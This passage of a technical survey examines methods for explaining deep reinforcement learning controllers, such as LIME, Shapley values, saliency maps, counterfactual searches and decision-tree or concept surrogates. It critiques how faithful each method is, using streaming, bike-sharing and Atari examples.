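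LIME's coefficients also depend on how far the altered states are from the original. If a controller switches from medium to high at exactly 12 seconds of buffer and no altered state has more than 11, every query returns medium and the buffer's coefficient is zero. A wider range of altered states gives a positive coefficient, but a linear fit does not show the threshold. The coefficients also did not explain why the controller acted differently in Patel and colleagues' two similar streaming states.

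### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, treat the features of a state as the players and the policy's output as the winnings. For *n* features, the share of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\Big(v(B_R + i) - v(B_R)\Big)$$

Here R runs over all *n*! orders in which the features could become known, and B_R is the set of features that come before *i* in R. The value v(C) is the controller's average output when only the features in the set C are known. The difference in brackets is the change in this average output when feature *i* also becomes known, and the Shapley value is the average of this change over all the orders.

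An invented controller with two features, buffer level and connection speed, illustrates the calculation. When the buffer is full, it chooses high with probability 0.9 if the connection is fast and 0.5 if it is slow. When the buffer is low, those probabilities fall to 0.3 and 0.1. All four situations are equally common, and the operator wants to explain the decision made with a full buffer and a fast connection.

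| Known features | Average probability of high |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.45 |
| Buffer full | 0.70 |
| Connection fast | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.90 |

The buffer's Shapley value is 0.275, the average of the 0.25 it adds when included first and the 0.30 it adds when included second. The connection's is 0.175, the average of 0.15 and 0.20. The two values sum to 0.45, the whole gap between the average decision and this one.

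Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the controller's average output for every subset of features. Each added feature doubles the number of subsets, so Pensieve's state of 25 numbers has more than 33 million. Each subset requires an average over many states in which the remaining features have been filled in. SHAP, the framework that Lundberg and Lee built on Shapley values in 2017, therefore usually estimates the values from a sample of subsets.

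Shapley values are far harder to compute when the inputs are images. For two Atari games, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) first uses a convolutional network to compress four frames of 84 by 84 pixels into 16 features. This makes the computation manageable, but the features no longer have names. One rule later derived for a Ms. Pac-Man agent checks whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, and a player can't learn anything about ghosts or pellets from that. The operator also needs the compressing network, not just the ability to query the policy.

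### Impossible states

Both methods may query the controller about states that cannot occur. In Pensieve's state, multiplying a past chunk's throughput by its download time gives the chunk's size. If LIME doubles a download time and leaves the throughput unchanged, the altered state describes a chunk twice as large as the one the player downloaded. Training included no states like this one, so the controller's response may bear little relation to its behaviour on real streams.

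Li and colleagues avoid such states by averaging only over states that fit the known features, in proportion to how often the policy encounters them:

$$v^{\pi}(C) = \sum_{s'} p^{\pi}(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(a \mid s')$$

The term s_C stands for the known features. Besides queries, the approach, which Li and colleagues call model-agnostic, needs recorded or simulated runs to estimate the probabilities p^π.

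The correction can make the explanation less faithful to the controller. Suppose a controller ignores the connection and chooses high if and only if the buffer is full. In the logs, 40% of states have a full buffer and a fast connection, 40% have a low buffer and a slow connection, and the two mixed cases make up 10% each. Knowing that the connection is fast then raises the probability of a full buffer, and therefore of choosing high, from 0.5 to 0.8. The formula gives the connection a value of 0.15 and the buffer 0.35, although the connection has no effect on the controller. Filling in the missing buffer level without regard to the connection would correctly give the connection zero, but the calculation would include combinations that are rare or impossible. This second calculation is better for finding out what the network responds to, wherever its states are realistic enough to trust.

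### Saliency maps for game agents

Researchers who study agents that play from the screen usually perturb one patch of pixels at a time. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) blurred a small region of the screen, measured how much the policy's output changed, and repeated this across the screen. Colouring each region by the size of the change produces a saliency map. Earlier maps had mostly come from gradients, and Greydanus and colleagues considered them poor. The blue layer of their own maps shows changes in the actor's output, which can be measured just by querying the actor. The red layer shows changes in the critic's estimate of future reward, so producing it also requires access to the critic.

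They used the maps to study what strong agents attend to, whether agents make decisions for the right reasons, how this changes during learning, and what causes bad play. A bright patch means that blurring those pixels changes the output, but it doesn't prove that the agent has learned to recognise an enemy or aim at a gap.

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined how often researchers had tested their interpretations of saliency maps. Of the 90 papers reviewed, 11 made a total of 46 claims based on these maps. All 46 claims assumed that the agent was focusing on the bright regions, and 40 also proposed an explanation of what it had learned. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence. Some claims were impossible to test, such as one that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy.

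### Changing the game instead of the picture

A blurred patch creates a screen that the game could never display. Atrey and colleagues instead used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets an experimenter set object positions and the score, then draws a valid screen from the altered game. The researchers trained agents on two games and tested three hypotheses, making gradient maps, blur maps and maps based on masking whole objects.

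The best-known hypothesis is that agents aim for tunnels in *Breakout*, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Agents often dig a tunnel through the wall, and saliency maps highlight the area around it, which suggests that the tunnel is their goal. If so, the highlighting should follow the tunnel when the wall moves sideways. Atrey and colleagues found that the highlighting grew stronger when they moved the bricks to the right and weaker when they moved them to the left. The paddle had been on the right, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern did not return.

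The other two hypotheses concerned *Amidar*, a maze game in which the player avoids enemies. In the saliency maps, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's figure, suggesting that the agent used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers, and followed 50 games for up to 1,000 steps in each condition. The agent's rewards fell by different amounts, but the score's brightness changed over time almost as it did in normal play. Correlations between the change in reward and the change in brightness ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant.

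Enemies also seemed to be brighter on the maps when they were near the player. Over 1,000 frames, brightness was significantly related to distance for two of the five enemies, but the slopes were tiny and in opposite directions. When the experimenters moved enemies towards or away from the player, they found no significant effect for any of them.

All three hypotheses failed, but for different reasons. Changing the score harmed the agent's performance, so the agent did depend on the score, as its brightness on the saliency map suggested. However, the map did not show which changes would do the most damage. In *Breakout*, the agent may respond to tunnels only where it usually digs them. The map would then be accurate, and the observer's mistake would be to assume that the agent responds to tunnels in general. We cannot infer from three tests on one type of agent how many of the 46 published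 claims are wrong, but the tests do support Atrey and colleagues' recommendation to use saliency maps to form hypotheses and game experiments to check them.

VisionMask, a later method described in *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024), is a network that takes a state and produces a separate map for each available action. An operator can compare the map for the chosen action with the map for an alternative. A single map of the overall change in output does not allow this comparison. But VisionMask's maps still highlight pixels or features, so a claim about tunnels would need the same kind of test as before.

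### An exact search for the nearest change of action

A counterfactual state is an altered state in which the controller would choose a different action. It explains why the controller did not choose that action by showing what would have had to differ. For example, the controller would have chosen "high" if the buffer had held two more seconds. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) cites Atrey and colleagues' results as a reason to doubt saliency maps, and gives a method for finding the nearest counterfactual states exactly.

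STACHE requires a deterministic policy and a state made up of discrete variables. To measure the distance between two states, it adds up the differences in the numerical variables and adds 1 for each categorical variable that differs. In a game where a taxi collects a passenger on a five-by-five grid, moving the taxi one square and changing the destination gives a distance of 2.

The search starts at the state in question and queries the controller about all neighbours at distance 1. It continues to the neighbours of any state where the action stays the same, but if the action changes at a state, it stops there. The connected states with the same action form the robustness region. The closest states with a different action are the minimal counterfactuals. The search cannot miss a closer one, because every state nearer than the closest change keeps the original action, so the search continues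 through it.

Elashkin and Grumberg applied this to a taxi agent at three stages of training. With the taxi at the passenger's square, the untrained agent tried to drive into a wall, and its region contained nine seemingly unrelated states. The half-trained and fully trained agents picked the passenger up, and their regions contained only three states, which differed in the destination. Moving the taxi or the passenger immediately changed the action, as it should. In a state where the taxi had to drive to the passenger, the half-trained agent went the wrong way, and its region contained only one state. The fully trained agent drove south and did the same in 125 connected states.

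Elashkin and Grumberg then examined an agent that crosses a small empty grid to reach a goal. In one state it kept moving forward across a region of 16 states, but in another the region had only two. They interpret the small region as a sign of brittleness and a lack of confidence. Size alone cannot establish this, because in the taxi results a region of three was a sign of competence when the task demanded precision. Even an agent that follows the best route must change its action somewhere, and the states beside that point will have small regions. An engineer has to judge whether the neighbouring actions make sense.

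STACHE queries the controller itself, so it makes no approximation error, but it still has the problem of impossible states. The taxi game's variables have 500 possible combinations, only 404 of which can occur in play, and the search may pass through the other 96. Elashkin and Grumberg acknowledge this and treat such states as useful probes of the policy's logic, but a minimal counterfactual that can never occur is a poor explanation of a decision for an operator.

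The operator's choice of units also affects the result. Measuring a streaming buffer in half-seconds instead of seconds would double every buffer distance, so the smallest change that alters the controller's action might then be in throughput rather than in the buffer.

Mapping a large region takes a lot of computation, so a shorter version of the search stops once it has found all the nearest counterfactuals. If each of Pensieve's 25 inputs could move up or down in single steps, there would be 50 states at distance 1, 1,250 at distance 2 and 20,850 at distance 3. The number of states grows so quickly that the search is practical only when a nearby state leads to a different action.

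### Searching with a simpler student

When a controller's input is an image, the smallest change that alters its action may be a few pixels that no person would notice. Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation*, avoid this by searching in a more readable version of the state. Their driving controllers take four successive images of the road as input. They train a small student network to imitate the controller from 24 numbers that describe the positions and speeds of the vehicles. They then use the student's gradients to search for a small change to these numbers that produces the desired action. They turn the altered numbers back into images and give them to the original controller. A counterfactual counts as valid only if the controller also switches to the action that the student chose.

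The last step, checking candidates on the original controller, removes those that are true only of the student. This is needed because a student can match its teacher's score without making the same decisions. In *Pong*, one student scored 9% more than its teacher, so it was not an exact copy.

Samadi and colleagues tested controllers from three training algorithms (A2C, DQN and PPO) on highway driving, roundabout driving and *Pong*. The table gives the percentage of valid counterfactuals. The figures in brackets are the better result of two rival methods that generate whole images.

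| Algorithm | Highway | Roundabout | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 97.4 (88.4) | 68.0 (28.1) | 76.0 (95.6) |
| DQN | 87.4 (99.8) | 60.6 (81.7) | 89.3 (91.8) |
| PPO | 97.4 (80.6) | 86.8 (73.1) | 91.8 (85.0) |

The student's route did best in five of the nine comparisons. It had a much clearer advantage in the size of its changes, altering less than 2% of the pixels in every case while the other methods altered more than half. In one highway scene, moving the car in front closer was enough to make a controller change lanes instead of accelerating, whereas another method placed a car off the road. The number of valid results depends heavily on how strongly the search favours small changes. When it favoured them strongly, validity for the PPO highway controller fell from 97% to 22%.

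Samadi and colleagues say that their method guarantees plausible counterfactuals, but their experiments do not establish this. The researchers measured how realistic the images looked and did not check whether real driving could have produced each vehicle's four successive positions.

The method needs paired data in which the same scene appears both as an image and as a list of objects, but it doesn't need gradients from the original controller. Pensieve already takes a short list of readable numbers, so an operator could search its inputs directly without using the student.

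### Counterfactuals for a bike-sharing controller

An experiment can avoid impossible states by accepting only those that the controller can reach. Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, tested this on a simulated bike-sharing network with five stations. Their controller reads 38 features, including stock levels and weather, then chooses two stations and how many bikes to move between them. The penalty for a shortage is 10,000 times the penalty for moving one bike.

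One study compared GANterfactual-RL with three RACCER methods. GANterfactual-RL learns from recorded states to generate a similar state that leads to another action. The RACCER methods look for such a state by trying sequences of actions in the simulator, and favour states that are only a few steps away, likely under the policy and reliably reachable. RACCER-HTS searches a tree of possible actions, and RACCER-Advance uses an evolutionary algorithm to search forward from the present. RACCER-Rewind starts a few steps in the past and searches for different decisions that would have led to another action now.

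From 306 recorded states, Gajcin and colleagues selected the 100 where the best and worst actions differed most. Each method found a counterfactual for 99% of them.

| Method | Training beforehand | Time per explanation | Plausible states | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | about 50,000 seconds | under 1 millisecond | 82% | 69% |
| RACCER-HTS | none | 191 seconds | 100% | 31% |
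| RACCER-Advance | none | 35 seconds | 100% | 57% |
| RACCER-Rewind | none | 71 seconds | 100% | 59% |

A state counted as plausible if no station held more bikes than its capacity and loans and shortages stayed within similar limits. The RACCER methods take their states from the simulator, so those states are always plausible. Nearly a fifth of the generated states broke these limits, so an operator would have to filter them out.

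The results in the last column are less encouraging for all four. Even RACCER-HTS changed about 12 of the 38 features on average, and GANterfactual-RL changed about 26. With that many differences, a person can't tell which one changed the controller's action. Gajcin and colleagues also accepted any different action as a counterfactual. The controller chooses among five sources, five destinations and ten quantities, so moving six bikes instead of five along the same route would count. They did not test whether the explanations helped anyone.

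The papers on GANterfactual-RL and the RACCER methods describe them as completely model-agnostic. GANterfactual-RL needs a log of the controller's behaviour, and the RACCER methods need a simulator that can restart from any chosen state. Gajcin and colleagues had to add this function to their simulator.

### Which moments decided the outcome

An operator whose stream has stalled may first want to know which of several hundred decisions to explain. *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) estimates the importance of each step from recorded states, actions and final rewards. The explainer turns the steps of each game into embeddings and uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model of how related points vary together, to represent similarities between steps and between games. A linear regression then predicts the final reward, and the weight on each step is its importance.

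These weights come from correlations, so Guo and colleagues checked them by intervening. They found the longest unbroken run among the most important steps, replayed the game up to that point, substituted random actions for the length of the run, and let the agent finish. The score for an explanation is

$$\log(l/T) - \log(|d|/d_{\max})$$

where *l* is the length of the run, T the length of the game, *d* the change in the final reward and d_max the largest possible change. Lower is better. If randomising 5% of the game changes the reward by half the maximum, the score is log 0.1, or about −2.3. EDGE got the best scores on *Pong* and on two simulated contests between robots.

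They also tested whether the important steps carried over to new games. From 2,000 wins they identified 30 steps that were often important, then forced the agent to act randomly at those steps in 500 new games. In *Pong*, the agent's win rate fell by 65 percentage points with the steps EDGE chose and by 30 with those chosen by the best alternative method. In the two robot contests, it fell by 35 points with EDGE's steps and 34 with the alternative's in one, and by 43 and 41 in the other. Both differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The experiment had no control with 30 randomly selected steps, so it doesn't show how much of each drop would have occurred whichever steps were chosen.

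EDGE's basic version assigns each time step a weight that stays the same in every game. This suits games that start from similar positions and develop in similar ways. In streaming, the connection might slow at the fortieth chunk for one viewer and at the two-hundredth for another, so fixed weights would miss the decisions that mattered.

*Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) avoids fixed weights. It trains a model to predict returns from videos, then masks parts of the input to find the states on which the prediction depends. But masking a video changes the predictor's input, not the agent's actions. The model may predict a poor return from a frame that shows an empty buffer, even if every decision at that point would have led to the same stall.

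*StateMask* (2023), by Cheng, Wu and colleagues, explains a fixed agent by training a second network to interfere with its actions. At each step, this mask network either lets the agent act or forces a random action, and it learns to interfere without reducing the agent's performance. The important steps are those where it has learned to let the agent act. Cheng and colleagues report higher fidelity than existing explainers and a theoretical guarantee that the masked agent performs similarly to the original.

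A mask network that never overrode the agent would meet this goal without showing which states matter. *RICE* (2024) presents a simplified version of the training that discourages this by adding a small reward for each random action. It measures a state's importance as the probability that the network leaves the agent in control. The agent's parameters don't change, but the mask network needs a simulator where it can override actions, because it should not be trained on live viewers.

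In this sense, a moment is important only if the controller's decision affects the outcome. With 25 seconds of video in the buffer, a random bitrate may only slightly reduce picture quality, so the mask network can randomize the choice. If the connection then fails for a minute, the stream stalls whatever the controller chooses, so the mask network can randomize that choice too. The stall is bad for the viewer, but the decisions that mattered may have come earlier, when the controller could still have built up a larger buffer.

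### From conditions to consequences

Altering the state shows how the action depends on the inputs around one decision, but not what the action was expected to achieve. Suppose the bike controller sends five bikes from station 2 to station 4, and a counterfactual state shows that it would have sent them to station 3 if station 3 had held two fewer bikes. The operator still doesn't know how many riders would have gone without a bike if the controller had sent the five bikes to station 3 today.

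EDGE and StateMask do measure outcomes, but only as a single total, which they compare with the result of random actions. A random transfer could be nearly as good as the chosen one or could empty the busiest station. A large average loss shows that the decision mattered, but the operator still doesn't know whether sending the bikes to station 3 would have been worse, or whether the harm would have come from shortages or the cost of moving bikes.

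## Experiments with simpler models that imitate the controller

LIME explains one decision at a time, so understanding a controller's general behavior would require a new explanation for every kind of state. A surrogate, usually a decision tree, can cover the whole policy. A tree for a streaming controller might first check whether the buffer holds less than five seconds of video, then check the last bitrate, and so on until it reaches an action.

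Two common ways to test such a surrogate are to count how often it chooses the same action as the controller and to let it run the system and measure its return. A surrogate can do well on one test and badly on the other.

### How VIPER extracts a decision tree

The obvious method is to record the controller's states and actions and fit a tree to them, but the tree may then perform badly when it controls the system. Suppose the tree once picks too high a bitrate and the buffer drops to two seconds. The controller rarely lets the buffer fall that far, so the recording contains few such states, and the tree makes more mistakes there.

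DAgger, an imitation method from 2011, corrects this by collecting states from the student's own runs. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, built their tree-extraction algorithm, VIPER, on DAgger. It works as follows:

1. Run the controller, and record the states it visits and the actions it chooses.
2. Draw a training set from these records, favouring states where a wrong action would be costly, and fit a tree.
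3. Let the tree run the system, and label each state it visits with the action that the controller would have chosen.
4. Add the new records to the old ones, fit another tree, and repeat. At the end, keep the tree that does best in tests.

The weight of a state in the second step is

$$\tilde{\ell}(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where V(s) is the expected return if the controller chooses the action, and the other term is the expected return after the worst possible action. Suppose that with 20 seconds in the buffer, the controller's bitrate leads to a return of 52 and the worst bitrate to 50. With two seconds in the buffer, the figures are 40 and 10. The weights are then 2 and 30, so a record of the second state is fifteen times as likely to enter the training set. The tree-fitting algorithm treats all its examples alike, and the repetition makes it use more of its branches on dangerous states.

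A state's weight depends on its worst action, even if the tree would never choose that action. When five of six bitrates are equally good and the sixth is disastrous, the state gets a high weight, although confusing the five good bitrates does no harm.

VIPER needs Q-values as well as queries and a simulator. For a controller like Pensieve, which outputs only action probabilities, VIPER uses log π(a | s) in place of Q. A state's weight is then large whenever the controller gives some action a tiny probability. This needs no critic, but the weight reflects how unlikely the controller is to take an action rather than how much worse the outcome would be if it did. The weights are therefore wrong wherever the controller gives a high probability to the wrong action.

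Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on the Atari game *Pong*, using seven numbers to describe the ball and paddle. The original network scored the maximum of 21 points. VIPER matched that score with a tree of 769 nodes, while DAgger without the weights needed 7,967. To score 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. VIPER's trees still do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023).

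The tree size needed depends on the task. A tree with three nodes was enough to balance a pole on a moving cart. For a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and earned a return of 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189. That tree imitates the controller well, but it is too large for anyone to read, so it doesn't explain the controller. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) adds that extracted trees perform poorly whenever a decision tree is a poor approximation of the expert.

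Another experiment used a simplified *Pong* in which the ball bounces off a wall instead of an opponent. Both the network and a 31-node VIPER tree played perfectly in 50 test runs. Bastani and colleagues then used a solver, a program that searches for exceptions to a logical claim, to check whether the tree could ever lose. The solver found a case near the edge of the screen where the paddle oscillates and may miss the ball. After they added a node to correct this, the solver proved that the tree never loses.

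The original network did not have this fault, so someone who had used the tree to explain the network would have wrongly blamed the network for it. The proof that the repaired tree never loses does not apply to the network, which may have other faults that nobody has found.

### Trees for network controllers

*Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) applied VIPER's weighting to Pensieve and to AuTO, which schedules data flows in a data centre. The paper's system, Metis, also prunes branches that add too little accuracy to justify their size. Pruning cut Pensieve's tree from up to 1,000 leaves, the end points where the tree gives an action, to 200. Converting either controller took less than 40 seconds. The weighting improved the tree's quality of experience, the score from Pensieve's reward formula, on 73% of the traces. The median gain over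 all traces was 1.5%.

The first two levels of Pensieve's tree sort states by the bitrate of the last chunk. Hand-written streaming rules usually start from the buffer level or the predicted throughput, so Meng and colleagues took this as a new finding. They rebuilt Pensieve's network with the last bitrate connected directly to the output layer, retrained it, and measured a 5.1% higher quality of experience on test traces. The tree had therefore helped them find a useful input. The result is weaker evidence that the original network relied on the last bitrate, because the direct connection might have helped even if that network had made little use of it.

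The researchers also investigated why Pensieve almost never chose two of its six bitrates, 1.2 and 2.85 Mbps. On a steady 3 Mbps link, the best policy is to stay at 2.85, but Pensieve chose it for only 0.4% of chunks and otherwise alternated between 1.85 and 4.3. The tree reproduced this behaviour, so an operator could have discovered this fault in Pensieve by studying the tree.

Trustee is a later system built on Metis. Patel, Han and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Agua* as better at balancing fidelity, complexity and stability, and it also produces a report for judging whether to trust a model. They used Trustee to explain Gelato, the streaming controller from *Plume*. The full tree had 195 decision nodes and 13 levels, and the pruned tree still had 61 nodes and 10 levels.

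To explain why Gelato chose a low bitrate while its buffer was recovering, they followed that state's path through the pruned tree. The path contained seven conditions on the buffer, the sizes of past chunks and the quality of future ones, such as "previous buffer value at most 0.91". An operator can check each condition but may still not see what kind of situation the seven describe together.

### From input features to concepts

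Agua, which Patel and colleagues developed in response, explains a controller's decisions using concepts such as "rapidly depleting buffer" or "volatile network throughput". Researchers in computer vision had already built networks that first predict concepts, such as whiskers or a tail, and then use them to recognise a cat. Adding such a concept layer to a controller would change the controller, so Agua instead trains a separate surrogate in five stages.

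First, a language model reads a survey paper about the control task and lists concepts that could matter for each possible action. The operator adds or removes concepts, and a program filters out those whose descriptions are too similar to one another. The final lists had 16 concepts for Gelato, eight for the congestion controller Aurora, and ten for LUCID, a network that detects denial-of-service attacks.

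Second, the language model fills in a template to describe each recorded state in words, for example that throughput was stable at first and then fluctuated slightly while the buffer stayed full.

Third, another model converts the descriptions and the concepts into vectors, and Agua uses cosine similarity to measure how closely the vectors point in the same direction. It labels a similarity below 0.2 "low", one between 0.2 and 0.6 "medium", and a higher one "high". Each state then has one label for every concept.

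Fourth, a small network δ learns to predict these labels from h(x), the controller's embedding of the state. It outputs 48 numbers, one for each of the three levels of each of the 16 concepts.

Finally, a linear function learns to reproduce the controller's output from those numbers:

$$y = W^{\top}\delta(h(x)) + b$$

A penalty on the weights W pushes many of them towards zero, so each decision depends on only a few concepts. To explain a decision, Agua multiplies each of the 48 numbers by its weight for the chosen action. The same calculation with another action's weights shows what would have favoured that action. Agua does not use the language model at this stage.

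Suppose strong network degradation contributes 3.6 to the score for low bitrate, and a stable buffer contributes −1. Agua uses a softmax function to turn these contributions into shares of the action's probability, which makes every share positive. If these were the only two contributions, the shares would be 99% and 1%. An operator who saw the small bar for the stable buffer could easily conclude that the buffer slightly favoured the low bitrate, when it counted against it.

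During training, no gradients reach the controller, so its parameters do not change. However, Agua needs the controller's embeddings, so a customer who can only send inputs to the controller and read its actions cannot use Agua. It also does not work on controllers without embeddings, such as decision trees.

Agua's main explanation for Gelato's low bitrate was "extreme network degradation." Patel and colleagues checked the input and found that download times had risen from one second to three before falling to two. This confirms that the state fits the description, but doesn't show that the download times caused the decision. To test that, an experimenter could give Gelato similar states with shorter download times and see whether the bitrate changes.

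The labels vary somewhat. When the language model described the same state repeatedly, the five strongest concepts overall appeared in the top five of a single description more than 80% of the time. When people filled in the template for 16 states, their five strongest concepts overlapped with the language model's by a little over 72%, though 16 states are too few for a precise estimate.

Patel and colleagues also used Agua to repair Aurora, whose sending rate swung widely on a steady connection. Agua repeatedly identified "rapidly increasing latency" before the rate fell. They concluded that Aurora had too little information about latency, so they gave it an average-latency input and extended its history from 10 steps to 15. They also lowered the learning rate and encouraged more exploration in training. The new controller stayed close to the link's capacity, but because they made all these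 changes together, we can't tell whether the diagnosis was right.

### What agreement measures

Patel and colleagues measure fidelity as the share of *n* test states in which the surrogate *f′* gives the same output as the controller *f*:

$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i) = f'(x_i)\big]$$

Trustee and Agua were trained on the same records. Two versions of Agua were tested, one with the open language model Llama 3.3 and one with GPT-4o.

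| Controller | Trustee, full tree | Trustee, pruned | Agua, Llama 3.3 | Agua, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gelato (streaming) | 0.946 | 0.949 | 0.982 | 0.983 |
| Aurora (congestion control) | 0.215 | 0.235 | 0.932 | 0.936 |
| LUCID (attack detection) | 0.991 | 0.977 | 0.996 | 1.000 |

Agua scored higher on all three. LUCID is the easiest case because it only labels traffic as harmless or hostile, and it learned from labelled examples rather than by trial and error.

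The gap for Aurora is so large partly because of the metric. Aurora outputs a number that changes the sending rate by anything from halving it to doubling it, and Patel and colleagues divided this range into bins. A surrogate that picks the neighbouring bin gets the same score as one that speeds up when Aurora slows down. Trustee's tree may therefore be closer to Aurora's behaviour than 21.5% suggests, and the average difference between their sending rates would measure how close.

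The two surrogates also use different inputs. Trustee's tree starts from the raw inputs, while Agua starts from the embedding, which already contains the results of much of the controller's computation. The table therefore doesn't show how much of Agua's advantage comes from its concepts. A tree trained on the same embeddings would be a fairer comparison.

Gelato chooses the quality of about 150 two-second chunks in five minutes of television. Agua agrees with 98.3% of Gelato's choices, so it differs on about 2.6 of these chunks, compared with 8.1 for Trustee's full tree. The differences hardly matter if they occur when the buffer is full, but if they occur just before a stall, the surrogate is wrong about the decisions that an operator is most likely to ask about.

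The worse possibility could be true even when the score is high, because stalls are rare. In the Puffer data described in *Plume*, fewer than 1% of traces were slow connections with a stall. If every trace contributed equally to the test set, a surrogate could be wrong throughout those traces and still score above 99%. The score also depends on how varied the controller's choices are. If Gelato chose the top quality 90% of the time, a program that always answered "top quality" would score 90%. Patel and colleagues include such a baseline in an appendix, and it would be a useful column in the table.

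### Agreement and return

Bastani and colleagues use a simple example to prove that ranking surrogates by how often they agree with the controller can put the worse one first. An agent starts in the middle of a row of 19 squares. A side exit one square before the left end gives a reward of 30, the right end gives 29.5, and the left end gives nothing. The controller walks left and takes the exit. One surrogate always walks left. It agrees with the controller on nine of the ten squares it visits, but it misses the exit and gets no reward. Another always walks right, agrees with the controller on only one square in ten, and gets a reward of 29.5.

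Metis is a real example of low agreement doing little harm. Its tree chose the same bitrate as Pensieve in only 84.3% of states, but when it ran the player on recorded mobile and broadband connections, its average quality of experience was within 0.6% of Pensieve's. This is probably because the errors in bitrate were small, as Meng and colleagues found.

Agreement on recorded states also becomes less relevant once the surrogate takes control. If each decision had an independent 98.3% chance of matching Gelato's, the chance of matching on all 150 chunks would be about 8%. After the first mismatch, the buffer and the last bitrate differ from what they would have been under Gelato. The agreement score was measured on states that Gelato reached, so it may not apply to the states that follow.

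Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, gives a mathematical limit on how much return a surrogate can lose. For a system with finitely many states and actions, the loss is at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where R_max is the largest possible size of a reward and ε is the share of the controller's discounted visits that fall in states where the two disagree. With 1.7% disagreement and γ at 0.99, the limit is 340 times R_max. But no two policies in such a system can differ by more than 200 times R_max, so the limit rules nothing out. Guaranteeing a loss of at most one R_max would take 99.995% agreement.

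An exact calculation has to include the cost of each disagreement:

$$J(\text{controller}) - J(\text{surrogate}) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d(s)\,A(s)$$

Here J is the expected return and d(s) is the share of the controller's discounted visits that fall in state *s*. A(s) is how much the surrogate would gain by taking the controller's action once in that state and then returning to its own choices, so it is zero wherever the two agree. On a small task with a key and a door, Garrido-Merchán used this identity to calculate a limit typically about 13,700 times tighter than the general one. The calculation used a complete model of the task, with all 16,944 reachable states. Nobody has such a model of the Internet, so an operator would have to estimate A(s) from simulated runs.

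### When the concept list leaves something out

Agua can only explain a decision with the concepts on its list, which may not include what the controller uses. Suppose a streaming controller lowers the bitrate when the next few chunks are unusually large, as in a fast action scene, but no concept on the list refers to chunk size. If large chunks usually arrive when the buffer is already draining, the surrogate can predict most of these decisions from "rapidly depleting buffer", so its fidelity stays high even though the operator learns the wrong reason.

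A concept list is complete if the concept scores are enough to recover the controller's decisions. Patel and colleagues come close to testing this by varying the number of concepts. With only a few concepts, fidelity was about the same as for a program that always predicts the most common action. Fidelity rose as they added concepts and then levelled off. They conclude that the added concepts captured more of the reasons behind the controller's decisions.

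The same curve could have another cause. Every concept adds three numbers calculated from the controller's embedding, and these numbers may contain information about the controller's action that is unrelated to the concept's name. A control experiment could run 16 irrelevant phrases through the same procedure. If fidelity remained high, then high fidelity with the original concepts would be poor evidence that they were the right ones.

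Even a complete list would not guarantee a faithful explanation. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that when a model can reach the same prediction in several ways, a post-hoc explanation may not reflect the one it used. An operator who suspects that chunk size is the real cause can test this by enlarging the upcoming chunks without changing the buffer. If the controller lowers the bitrate, the operator can add chunk size to the list.

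### Linear regions and logic rules

Deproost and colleagues' 2026 surrogate divides the states into regions and fits a separate linear function to the controller's actions in each one, rather than using a single large tree or a list of concepts. Each state belongs to the region whose central point is nearest, a division known as a Voronoi diagram. The method starts with a single region. In each round it fits the linear functions, then uses the original controller's critic to estimate the value of the surrogate's action in each state. It places new centres among the states with the lowest values, provided they are far enough from the existing centre.

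Deproost and colleagues had the surrogates control four simulated systems and compared their average returns over 20 runs with those of the original controllers.

| Task | Original return | Surrogate return | Loss | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal while avoiding a pit | 15.2 | 13.5 | 11% | 3.6 |
| Driving a weak car up a hill | 93.7 | 90.8 | 3% | 5.8 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 161.8 | 154.8 | 4% | 55.9 |
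| Walking on two legs | 313.0 | 226.0 | 28% | 116.7 |

The explanation for the car is easy to read. In one run with three regions, the function for the region closest to the top of the hill is a constant push to the right. The walking robot has 24 input variables, so the 117 linear functions in its surrogate contain about 2,800 coefficients for each component of the action. This makes the surrogate hard to read, and it also loses more than a quarter of the return.

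When the researchers placed the centres at random, the spacecraft surrogate earned 160.8, slightly more than with the critic, but used 152 regions, so the critic's main benefit on this task was a smaller surrogate. Part of the problem may be that the method looks for states with a low value rather than a large loss of value. If a spacecraft is about to crash whatever it does, every action has a low value, and the method may add regions there even if the surrogate copies the controller perfectly. VIPER's weight avoids this by subtracting the value of the worst action from the value of the controller's choice.

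Garrido-Merchán's surrogate is a list of rules in the programming language Prolog. For the key-and-door task, a program records the controller's most probable action in every reachable state and then builds rules that cover as many of these decisions as possible. A rule might move the agent towards the key if the agent does not have it. The computer uses the first rule that applies, so the list can be used both to perform the task and to explain it.

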